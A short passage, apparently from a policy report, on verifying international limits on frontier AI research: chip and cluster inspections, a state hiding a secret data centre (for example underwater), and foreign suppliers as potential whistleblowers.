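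Chip checks still make a hidden programme harder, because most computing power is in large clusters that inspectors are likely to know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a cheater with a small secret data centre would also want to use monitored clusters, where checks might catch the cheating. But those checks can't stop researchers from developing better training methods at the secret site and using them there.

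The state's own employees may be too frightened to report such a site, but its suppliers may not be. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Only a few companies have built one, and if the government hires a foreign company, some of the people who know about the site will live beyond the reach of the government's police.
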